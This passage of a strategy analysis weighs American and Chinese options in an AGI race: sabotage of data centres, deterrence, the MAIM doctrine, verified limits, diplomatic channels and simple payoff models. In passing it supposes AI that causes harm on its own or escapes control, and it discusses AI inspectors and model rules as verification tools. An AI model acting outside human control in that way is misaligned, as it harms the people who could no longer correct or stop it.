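Protective measures stop an attack before it reaches its target, hide the target, toughen it or make its loss matter less. A laboratory might put air defences around a data centre, keep secret which site is training its next model, screen its staff for spies and store backups of its models in allied countries. Mueller also includes damaging the attacker's weapons before it can use them, for example by breaking into the networks that Chinese hackers work from. Beijing would regard that as an attack, even if Washington considered it self-defence.

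Protection uses resources whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose that spreading work over more sites wastes 5 per cent of a project's computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, the project loses 0.6 months of progress a year. An attack that removed 40 per cent of computing power for 12 months would set the project back 4.8 months, and spare chips that made up half the loss would save 2.4 of them. In terms of time alone, the precaution is worthwhile if the annual chance of such an attack is above 25 per cent. If the precaution wastes only 1 per cent of computing power, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

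A company that makes this calculation will probably ignore the benefit to the whole country of being a less tempting target. Mueller expects private companies to resist the sacrifices, and the government has limited influence over them. Jackson (2026) is more hopeful in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. In some of his scenarios, modest advantages in resilience compound into a decisive competitive edge, because resilient countries lose less to AI accidents of every kind. This is a good argument for measures that also help against fires and software failures, but a weak one for air defences.

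Protection also works badly against cheap attacks because, as Mueller notes, an attacker that spends almost nothing has little reason to refrain even if it will probably fail. If a hacking operation had an expected cost of 1 instead of 5, the Americans would have to push e below 2 per cent to make it unprofitable. An adversary can also look for whatever its rival forgot to protect, such as an unguarded substation that powers a laboratory with excellent cybersecurity. Mueller recommends "red teaming", in which the defender's own experts plan attacks to find such gaps.

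Hardened or hidden sites can look like preparation for a bid for AGI dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Adam Khoja treat heavy hardening as a possible "drastic escalation". They say a state that hardened its project while refusing to negotiate would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions. Mueller thinks most protective measures pose little threat, because they provide hardly any offensive military power.

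Whether hardening lowers the risk of attack depends on the measure. Spare transformers and extra copies of a model reduce the damage from an attack without hiding what the Americans are doing. A secret underground training centre hides the work and takes away China's means of stopping it. It also takes years to build, and China might want to attack before it is finished. In the earlier example of a sabotage campaign, waiting a year was China's better choice unless there was more than roughly a 36 per cent chance that the project would finish or move out of reach. Starting construction on a bunker could raise the chance above that level. If the United States wants hardened sites, it would be safer to build them well before anyone thinks AGI is close.

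### Making attacks costly

The United States already pays for armed forces that can punish China, so threatening retaliation costs less than defending every data centre. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage a large attack. Even a small chance of a catastrophic response is a serious deterrent, and a few missile strikes that killed hardly anyone would not cripple the American AI industry.

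Small attacks are harder to deter because nobody would believe a threat to start a war over one sabotaged training run. A government can make its threats more credible by committing to them publicly, which makes backing down embarrassing. It can also announce red lines, meaning specific acts that will bring retaliation. But a precise red line shows an opponent how far it can safely go, and leaders often fail to enforce red lines. For example, Russia repeatedly warned Western countries of grave consequences if they armed Ukraine, but they kept sending weapons.

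Mueller mentions another way to gain credibility: putting likely targets near civilians so that any attack seems more likely to escalate. Delaney, in his review for IAPS, suggests that those who want sabotage to remain possible should favour remote data centres, which an attacker could disable with fewer deaths and less danger of war. An official can't do both, and would first need to decide whether the aim is to prevent every attack or to keep attacks small.

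Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. In the example from "What an attacker would risk", China gained 18 from the attack and would lose 25 if the Americans identified it as the attacker and retaliated. The threat would work only if their chance of identifying China were above 72 per cent. If that chance stayed at 20 per cent, they would have to threaten a loss of more than 90, which would be hard to believe after a limited hack. Mueller calls better attribution "unequivocally desirable", and it seems to be the rare measure with no serious drawback, because it deters only governments that plan to attack.

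The forces a country needs to retaliate can frighten governments that have no plan to attack it. Missiles that the United States could use to respond to an attack on its data centres could also destroy Chinese ones, so Beijing might build more missiles, which Washington would then have to counter. Automating retaliation would make the threat even more credible, but an automatic system could strike China because of a Russian hack or a bug.

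### Making attacks unnecessary

Leaders may attack despite poor odds if the alternative looks bad enough. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders faced an American oil embargo and went to war with the much stronger United States. American chip controls put far less pressure on China, but Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might reason similarly.

Reassurance would be meant to make an American lead more tolerable to China. The possibilities Mueller raises include joint development by American and Chinese companies, exchanges of technology, and openness about the purpose of American projects. Even a multinational project without China might help, if Beijing believed that America's allies would act as a restraint. He doesn't expect quick results, because reputations change slowly and foreign governments believe actions over words, especially when the actions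 fit what they already suspect.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can remedy a commitment problem by giving up some of the source of its new strength or transferring it to its rival. With AI, that source would mostly be computing power. Washington could relax its chip export controls as its own capacity grew, or let Chinese companies rent more computing power in American data centres. Exporting chips would reassure Beijing more than renting out computing power, because Washington could end a rental agreement the day it reached AGI but couldn't take back chips already in China.

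However, Mueller says rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, which favours renting. A benefit that Washington can withdraw gives China a reason to behave well, but to feel safe, China may also need one that Washington can't withdraw. Either kind would also help China's AI projects and armed forces, so a government that wanted lasting superiority would undermine its own goal by offering them.

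Delaney considers a more unusual promise, in which American companies would write into their models' rules that an AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. This is meant to address the commitment problem, because the rule would bind later presidents as well as the present one. But China would have to verify that the model inside the laboratory followed the rule and that no unrestricted copy existed. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

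Mueller advises the leading country to "avoid overselling" what AGI could do for its armed forces if its rival is already worried. The Two Moonshots exercise gives some support for this advice. Predd, Chessen and Smith found that players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The government has limited influence over how AGI is described, because AI companies are more vocal and need investors. But officials control what they tell Congress, and Beijing has good reason to take budget requests seriously. Officials could ask for money for chips and power stations without claiming that the winner will dominate the world.

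### MAIM as a deliberate policy

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to deter states from bidding for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. If one does, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeds, and since every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues combine MAIM with two other policies: keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile states, and using AI to strengthen the country's own economy and armed forces.

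Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) claim that it is already the default condition, because states have the motive and means to sabotage a rival's AI projects without signing any agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI and prepare attacks on its data centres. The biggest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, laboratories have lax security, and chips depend on fragile supply chains. A government might therefore be part of a MAIM arrangement without having chosen to join one.

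Left alone, this condition could be dangerous, so its supporters propose several measures to make it steadier:

- States agree on, or at least make clear, an escalation ladder, which is a sequence of responses from mild to severe. A spoiled training run can then serve as a warning before anyone considers missiles.
- They explain which AI projects threaten their security, so that a rival doesn't mistake sabotage of a dangerous project for an attack on its whole economy.
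- They keep discussing their red lines as the technology changes.
- They avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals can no longer stop them by limited means.
- They let each other verify what large data centres are doing, possibly with AI inspectors that protect commercial secrets.

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but the two work quite differently.

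| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that rivals see as a threat to their survival |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables the project |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The rivals' ability to sabotage |
| Whether the victim must know who did it | Yes | No |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until verification can take over |

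Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that these differences make AI deterrence much less dependable, because retaliation and attribution would both be less reliable than with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a saboteur can stop a project without waiting for an attack or admitting responsibility. This is a good reply if the aim is only to stop the project, but it is less convincing if sabotage is supposed to be a warning, because the laboratory may blame its own engineers for a spoiled training run and not realize it was sabotaged.

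For the United States, accepting MAIM would mean giving up any bid for AGI dominance and leaving its AI projects partly exposed to attack. Many Americans would find the second condition particularly hard to accept. Mueller adds that keeping the American AI industry vulnerable would also be difficult in practice, because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies.

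### Objections to MAIM

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that under MAIM, neither side could see the other's progress well enough to know when to act. Each would watch its rival with near-paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem and that MAIM at least offers transparency as a remedy.

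The problem exists without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but a doctrine of acting on uncertain intelligence makes mistakes more dangerous. The CIA misjudged the date of China's first nuclear test by months, and officials following a MAIM policy would rely on similar estimates about software. Rivals also have to trust each other somewhat before they will accept the remedy.

Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line. According to Delaney, the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would give China an obvious reason to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently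 destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold.

Intelligence recursion is a better threshold than "AGI" because inspectors could at least look for evidence of it. But laboratories automate their research gradually. Even MiniMax's claim to have automated most of its coding falls well short of full autonomy, and nobody has said how much automation would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss David Abecassis's objection that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections give it months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if it turned out to be faster. Months would be enough time to launch a cyberattack prepared in advance, but hardly enough to climb a long escalation ladder with pauses for negotiation.

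Sabotage may also fail to deter because its damage is temporary. Rehman and his co-authors argue that a determined state may as well continue its project, since sabotage might end it but giving it up certainly would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the state, which would have to spend money on defence instead of research, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions by continuing after repeated warnings.

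Those benefits are real, but they involve repeated attacks. The earlier estimate that sabotage had an expected cost of 5 assumed a half per cent chance of nuclear war. If sabotage carried that risk each time, repeating it once a year for ten years would bring the total risk to nearly 5 per cent. MAIM might be an acceptable way to gain a year or two but a bad way to gain twenty, so it matters a lot whether verification actually replaces it.

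The most serious objection, from Rehman and colleagues, is that the threat to sabotage AI is coercive and would leave both countries permanently threatening to start a war under ambiguous conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat self-defence because they see the attempt to gain total dominance as the aggressive act. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger, and compare the idea to mutual assured destruction, which they say would have sounded absurd in 1930.

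The defence of MAIM assumes that governments already fear being dominated by AI, or soon will. Public evidence suggests that China's leaders don't yet have this fear. If the United States adopted a doctrine that superintelligence was worth attacking, it would strongly hint to them that they should, well before the verification meant to make the doctrine safe was in place. If Chinese leaders became afraid even without such a doctrine, MAIM's ladder of limited responses would be much more attractive, because the alternative would probably be sabotage without any rules.

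Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against relying on missiles but a weaker one against sabotage, because an attacker seeking only a few months' delay could target the few sites that train the best models.

In his review for IAPS, Delaney roughly estimates the chance that MAIM would work as its supporters predict at about 25 per cent. This is the product of a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, a 60 per cent chance that, if it did, Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down.

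The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't back down. The Americans might then move their AI into protected sites and carry on, or fight. It is hard to call an arrangement stable when it has a 25 per cent chance of restraining the United States and a 17 per cent chance of leading to such a confrontation. Delaney's estimates are personal judgements, though, and he would presumably change them if states adopted the stabilising measures.

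### Restraint and resilience instead of sabotage

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects MAIM's premise that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. He expects it to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Biology, for example, may be too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly, and discoveries still need testing and manufacturing. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country becomes able to dominate the other, and therefore no obvious moment to attack. He expects trouble to come first from terrorists with AI-designed diseases, or from AI that causes harm on its own.

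His alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities against other countries.
2. The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI programmes, including its ability to identify who is behind an attack.
3. It keeps investing, so that it never falls decisively behind.
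4. It makes its AI industry and its society harder to disable, through dispersed sites, better cybersecurity and plans for running essential services during a disruption.

Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, and MAIM makes striking first the policy. He wants both countries to keep enough retaliatory power that neither could expect to launch an attack prompted by superintelligence without suffering retaliation.

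His plan would have the United States stop threatening to attack Chinese AI, and presumably stop planning to. CNAS's proposed exercise on "when and how" to intervene would conflict somewhat with a formal promise never to do so. The promise would be a real sacrifice for officials who want to keep every option open, but it would weaken one of Beijing's reasons for early sabotage, the fear that the United States might attack once it has AGI.

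A promise made years earlier would restrain the leader least when it has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly, which is also when Burdette and Demelash think it is most likely to attack. Mazarr concedes that promises alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the two countries trust each other too little, but he hopes to build other measures on those promises. In the meantime, a promise could still influence budgets and war plans, and an attack is harder to order when nobody has prepared for it.

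His forecast of gradual progress is the riskier assumption. He says the plan has "shock absorbers" in case he is wrong, meaning mainly its resilience and intelligence measures. These would limit the damage from a surprise attack, but they might not help much against a rival that was years ahead after a few months of automated research. The third part of the plan, constant investment, could also look to Beijing like an attempt to pull ahead, which would make the restraint promised in the first part harder to believe.

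Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on predicting how AI will develop. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI gives its adversaries, and try to keep its options open. It would not try to win the AGI race or slow it down.

Rideout proposes that the United States stop treating being first to AGI as its main protection. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review on a blog, Frelinger and Mueller object that an all-out race relies on too many assumptions at once. The United States would have to get AGI first, benefit from it quickly, keep rivals from copying it, avoid being attacked and control the upheaval at home. According to the review, they also propose a new intelligence centre to monitor foreign AI and a new agency to develop countermeasures quickly.

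The same review is anonymous but makes several criticisms worth considering. Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap, but dispersed sites, protected staff and new agencies cost money and could slow research. Beijing might see the preparations as evidence that Washington was getting ready for a breakout. If AI improves itself very fast, surviving the transition may only postpone defeat.

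The review's other complaint is that Frelinger and Mueller doubt anyone can detect AGI but expect an intelligence centre to detect dangerous uses of it. This complaint is less damaging because a new drone or missile defence must eventually be built and tested, and factories and test flights are easier to see than progress in a model.

Under either strategy, American companies could keep working on AGI and competing much as they do now, while the government gave up trying to turn their success into domination. That makes both easier to win support for in Washington than a pause, but China would still have to accept American companies getting closer to AGI every year.

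### Limits that both sides could check

An agreed limit on AI development would reduce the danger more directly. For example, if both countries stopped short of fully automating AI research, neither would have to fear that the other was about to gain an insurmountable lead. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

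Checking such a limit is hard because a data centre that trains a forbidden model can use much the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. Satellite images can show large buildings and help estimate their electricity use, but they can't show what the chips inside are calculating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, say AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar and mixed together that inspectors would need a very close look, which could reveal commercial secrets or military weaknesses.

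Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about two techniques. The first would confirm where chips are by having a trusted computer send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. This could show that chips hadn't left a declared region, but not how they were being used. The second would check that with an AI inspector, which could examine the records inside a data centre and report only whether it had found a violation. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

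Inspections also have to work quickly. If a country that cheated needed six months to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of catching it in any month, it would finish undetected about 53 per cent of the time. If the monthly chance were 30 per cent, it would escape about 12 per cent of the time. The faster AI can improve itself, the less time inspectors have, so a limit set well short of automated research would be easier to enforce than one set just short of it. Delaney warns that without good verification each side would feel pressure to cheat first.

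Vaynman and Volpe suggest an easier goal, which is to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military AI to use distinct hardware, markings or safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to large markets. The arrangement could reduce uncertainty about AI weapons, but China would still have a motive to attack a laboratory if it feared that a civilian model might later design weapons.

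Some opponents think limits on AI would mainly help China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, argues that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. The institute also argues that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, which doesn't suit a technology with uses throughout the economy.

That second objection is correct about a ceiling, since China could keep improving until it reached the level where the Americans had stopped. It is less true of a freeze, which would stop both countries where they were and preserve the American lead. But China has little reason to accept a permanent second place, and a smaller gap would give it less reason to attack. The shrinking lead that the institute counts as a cost is therefore part of how a ceiling would prevent an attack. An American official who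 wants both safety from attack and the largest possible lead will have to trade some of one for the other.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI but have not limited its development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, but the agreement did concern the most serious danger, the use of nuclear weapons.

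Trump and Xi held a summit in May 2026, and on 25 September Washington announced two further results of their contacts: a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios called the latter the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

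The difference in names may be trivial, or it may show that the two governments disagree about the subject. The American name suggests that Washington expects superintelligence and wants to talk about it, while the Chinese one could equally cover export controls or factory robots. Mueller recommends such talks because they could make the present situation a little more tolerable to both sides. He also points out that people who predict amazing changes in AI often assume that hostility between the two countries will never change.

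In a crisis, the incident channel could be more useful than the dialogue. In the earlier example of failed sabotage, Beijing put its nuclear forces on alert without first asking Washington about the American software it had found. Beijing might not have believed the answer, but a call would at least have gained some time.

A channel helps only if people use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused. Chinese officials tend to treat communication as a sign of good relations and withdraw it when relations are bad, which is when Americans see it as most necessary. The two governments would benefit from practising with the AI channel during small incidents. They could also agree in advance which officials will answer and how soon.

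The channel and the dialogue could help prevent an accident or a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but neither limits what either country may build. A Chinese government that fully understood the American project and feared it would have the same reason to attack as before.

### Signs that a measure is failing

The absence of an attack is poor evidence that a measure works. China could be holding back because it feels reassured, because it doesn't believe AGI will be built, or because it is waiting to see whether the American project succeeds. Officials should decide beforehand what signs would show that a measure is failing, and watch for them while there is still time to change it.

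| Measure | Sign of failure | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening and dispersal | A red team can still stop training by disabling one site or supplier | The companies have protected the wrong things |
| Threats of retaliation | Small intrusions continue after public warnings, and attribution takes months | China doesn't expect to pay for them |
| Reassurance | Chinese officials begin to describe American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival | American actions are outweighing American promises |
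| MAIM | Laboratories suffer repeated sabotage but speed up or go underground | The attacks provoke the racer without deterring it |
| A promise not to attack | Either side goes on preparing strikes on the other's AI | Its own armed forces don't take the promise seriously |
| Verified limits | Inspectors face delays, or electricity use rises faster than the declared number of chips | Someone may be preparing to break out |
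| Talks and the incident channel | Test calls go unanswered, or one side cancels meetings over trade disputes | The channel may be closed when a crisis comes |

Officials should be especially concerned if several signs appear together while AI progress is speeding up. A cancelled meeting could be a protest about tariffs, but a harmless explanation would be much less likely if the cancellation came with a burst of intrusions into laboratories and an order moving Chinese AI researchers to protected sites.

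Some signs are ambiguous even when American intelligence sees them clearly. If China built many more mobile launchers and decoys, it might be doing so because it feared for its nuclear deterrent, in which case reassurance would have failed. But they would also make China harder to disarm, giving it less reason to attack American data centres. If Washington responded by improving its ability to find and destroy the launchers, it would lose that benefit.

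## Whether racing still serves the racer

An American official who knows how likely a Chinese attack is must still compare a bid for AGI dominance with restraint, because a dangerous policy can be the best one available. People who want the United States to race usually think the alternative is worse. Restraint here means that Washington makes no such bid while American companies go on developing AI for their own reasons, as in Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy. This differs from a halt, which would make the United States lose much more of its lead.

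### The trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that the case for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. If the advantage weren't decisive, a state could tolerate coming second, and if rivals didn't understand the technology, they wouldn't be racing to get it.

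The first assumption holds only if superintelligence brings a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. Superintelligence would also have to break nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities has not been decisively beaten.

A rational, informed Chinese leader would believe all this too. He would see an American project about to permanently remove his country's main protection. Katzke and Futerman think he might attack with hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the fighting would stay limited. He would have to act before the project was finished. They don't expect him to start an all-out nuclear war, which would be as bad for China as losing.

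The problem remains, in their view, whether or not Chinese espionage succeeds. If spies can steal the American model, the United States pays for the race and China keeps up cheaply. If American security stops them, China has more reason to use force. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

### Three ways out

Katzke and Futerman say that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought its own chance of winning was high enough.

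They dismiss Chinese unawareness because an unaware China would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. This is a bit too quick, since Washington might want to finish before Beijing became aware. Public evidence suggests that China's leaders don't yet think AGI would be decisive, so their unawareness may well protect a US project today. That protection would be hard to keep. A president who asked Congress for an AGI Manhattan Project would have to explain why it was urgent, and Beijing would hear the explanation. Rapid progress would also alert Beijing. The United States would need China to stay complacent until an attack could no longer reach the project, and if China were that complacent, the United States could go more slowly.

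Keeping a project this large secret looks harder still. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union. A laboratory might hide something narrower, such as how good its best unreleased model is. This could postpone an attack, but it could also provoke one. A rival that can't see inside a project may strike without good evidence, as Debs and Monteiro found for nuclear programmes.

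If China expected to win, it would have no reason to attack. But Katzke and Futerman point out that the race would then have to be dangerously close, with both countries putting nearly everything into speed. The United States would not have the comfortable lead that advocates of racing often say would leave time to make the technology safe.

But China only has to expect that second place will be bearable, as Mueller's "fast follower" would, not that it will win. Someone who argues for racing because the winner takes everything can't consistently make this argument, but it may still be true.

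The list also leaves out deterrence. China could understand superintelligence, see the American project clearly, expect to lose and still decide that an attack would fail or bring ruin. Katzke and Futerman mention American retaliation, but they rely heavily on the possibility that China would expect a limited attack to stay limited. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for China's choice, sabotage was often worthwhile, but missile strikes hardly ever were. The trap is therefore a good argument that racing gives China a motive to attack, but a weaker one that racing leads to war.

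### Winning means stopping everyone else

Getting AGI first would not end the race. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the winner would also have to stop its rivals, since otherwise they would soon have AGI as well. Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent the development of AGI, sees four ways in which a race can end:

- An agreement or some outside force stops it.
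- One side gets AGI and stops the others.
- The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre then asks how a winner would stop the others. Using superior weapons would be war, and using cyberattacks would probably lead to one. He considers it magical thinking to expect an AI to persuade rival governments to give up, and he is equally skeptical that the winner could buy them out. Rival governments could foresee that the race would end with their own loss of power, and they would try to steal or destroy the leader's AI before it did. Aguirre expects them to start small, with sabotaged training runs or attacks on chip manufacturing, but he thinks the attacks would stop only when all the parties had lost either the ability to race or the ability to attack.

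Aguirre's list of endings is too short. The United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb, neither stopped the other, and they avoided war. He partly anticipates this example, saying that the superpowers eased their arms race once they understood that nobody could win a nuclear war. He thinks two countries with superintelligence would fare worse, either losing control of it or ending up fighting. But a state could also lead in AI for decades without disarming anyone, if AI turned out less decisive than he fears.

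The argument is much stronger against a bid for dominance. A country that wants lasting superiority has to stop others from catching up, by force if nothing else works, while one that only wants to be rich and secure can let them. Burdette and Demelash think a war over AGI is most likely when a country seeks lasting superiority. Any estimate of what winning is worth should therefore account for what it would take to stop China.

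### The break-even point

The racer's choice can be written as a short sum. Racing pays if

(1 − a) × G − a × D > R

which is the same as

a < (G − R) / (G + D)

where

- a is the chance that racing brings an attack;
- G is the expected value of racing if nobody attacks;
- R is the value of restraint;
- D is the loss if somebody does attack.

G has to account for the chance that the United States races and loses. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the United States and a Chinese victory is worth −20. If a bid gives the United States a 55 per cent chance of winning, G is 55 − 9, or 46. If restraint gives it a one in three chance, R is 20. All these values are invented, as are the losses of 10 for sabotage, 200 for a missile strike and 1,000 for a nuclear war.

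With these values, racing pays as long as the chance of attack is below about 46 per cent for sabotage, 11 per cent for a missile strike and 2.5 per cent for nuclear war. Other assumptions give quite different limits:

| Assumption | G | R | Limit for sabotage | Limit for a missile strike | Limit for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 46 | 20 | 46% | 11% | 2.5% |
| A Chinese victory is five times as bad (−100) | 10 | −33 | None | 21% | 4.3% |
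| Any lead fades, so winning and losing both matter half as much | 23 | 10 | 39% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Restraint gives a 50 per cent chance of winning | 46 | 40 | 11% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

In the second row, racing would be better than restraint however high the risk of sabotage, because even a sabotaged bid yields −10, while restraint yields −33.

The third row reflects a disagreement among economists and strategists. RAND describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until they erase an early lead in AGI, and another in which the leader could make its advantage permanent. Advocates of a bid usually assume the lead would be permanent. If they are wrong, the bid is worth less and the United States should accept less danger to pursue it.

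The formula understates the value of racing in one respect, because it treats a sabotaged project as a failed one. If sabotage instead cut the American chance of winning by 30 per cent, from 55 to about 39 per cent, racing would still be worth about 26, compared with 20 for restraint, even if the sabotage was certain to happen. At the starting values, then, the danger of war, rather than sabotage, could make racing a mistake. But if restraint was worth 40, as in the last row, the same sabotage would be enough to make racing the worse choice.

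Restraint doesn't bring complete safety either. American companies would still be working on AGI, and China might attack them anyway. If q is the chance of an attack under restraint, and R now means the value of restraint when nobody attacks, the bid pays as long as

a − q < (1 − q) × (G − R) / (G + D)

The left side is the risk that the bid adds. Suppose the chance of nuclear war would be 4 per cent with a bid. If it would be zero under restraint, the bid adds 4 points, which is above the limit of 2.5, so the bid is a bad one. If it would be 2 per cent under restraint, the bid adds only 2 points, which is below the new limit of about 2.4, so the bid is worth making. An official who attributes every danger from AI to the bid will therefore reject some bids that are worth making.

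Under the guesses in "How likely an attack is, and which side would strike first", a bid raises the risk of sabotage by 6 points, from 46 to 52 per cent, and the risk of an open strike by about half a point. At the starting values, both increases are far below the limits, and racing is clearly the better choice. In the last row of the table, the limit on added sabotage risk is 5.8 points, so the added sabotage risk alone is just enough to make the bid a mistake. The two cases have the same attack risk but differ in how much the bid improves the American chance of winning, which advocates of racing seldom examine closely.

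The risk Aguirre describes can matter more than Chinese sabotage. If stopping China after an American victory carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the value of winning would fall from 100 to 45, and G to about 16. Restraint would then be the better choice even if China never attacked. Racing becomes the worse choice once that risk exceeds roughly 4 per cent.

### When both countries choose

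The calculation so far treats Chinese policy as a fixed risk, but Beijing will also decide whether to race. The usual argument for racing is that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints that last pair in a confusing order, but their text is clear.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still justify holding back. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10,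 the country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

They also show why a sensible government might race anyway. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it under control. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which would be a disaster for the United States whether or not China kept control of it. A government that cares only about national survival would race, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance. The example leaves out war. If racing also carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of a catastrophic war, holding back would be safer.

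In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how the payoffs and each country's chance of getting AGI first determine whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers.

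The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25 (again, invented numbers), that gain is 20.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
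| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if neither accelerated. When c is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. The paper calls this a coordination game, which has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The two groups disagree more about how dangerous a race would be than about strategy.

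c doesn't represent a preventive attack well, because the attack would fall mostly on the country that was racing. Suppose accelerating also exposes that country to an expected loss of 25 from attack, equivalent to a 2.5 per cent chance of nuclear war on the earlier scale. With c at 10, accelerating would bring 45 against a cautious rival, compared with 60 for holding back, and 25 against an accelerating rival, compared with 30. Holding back would then be better in either case. If the expected loss were only 5, from sabotage, accelerating would still be better, since a country could get 65 by accelerating alone, compared with 60 for holding back.

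Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of attack will work roughly this way, but with these numbers the threat has to be large. An expected loss below 10 leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, and an expected loss of 25 means living with a real chance of nuclear war.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, with AGI arriving by chance in one of them. Until then both countries earn something from ordinary AI. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint lasts as long as

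((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

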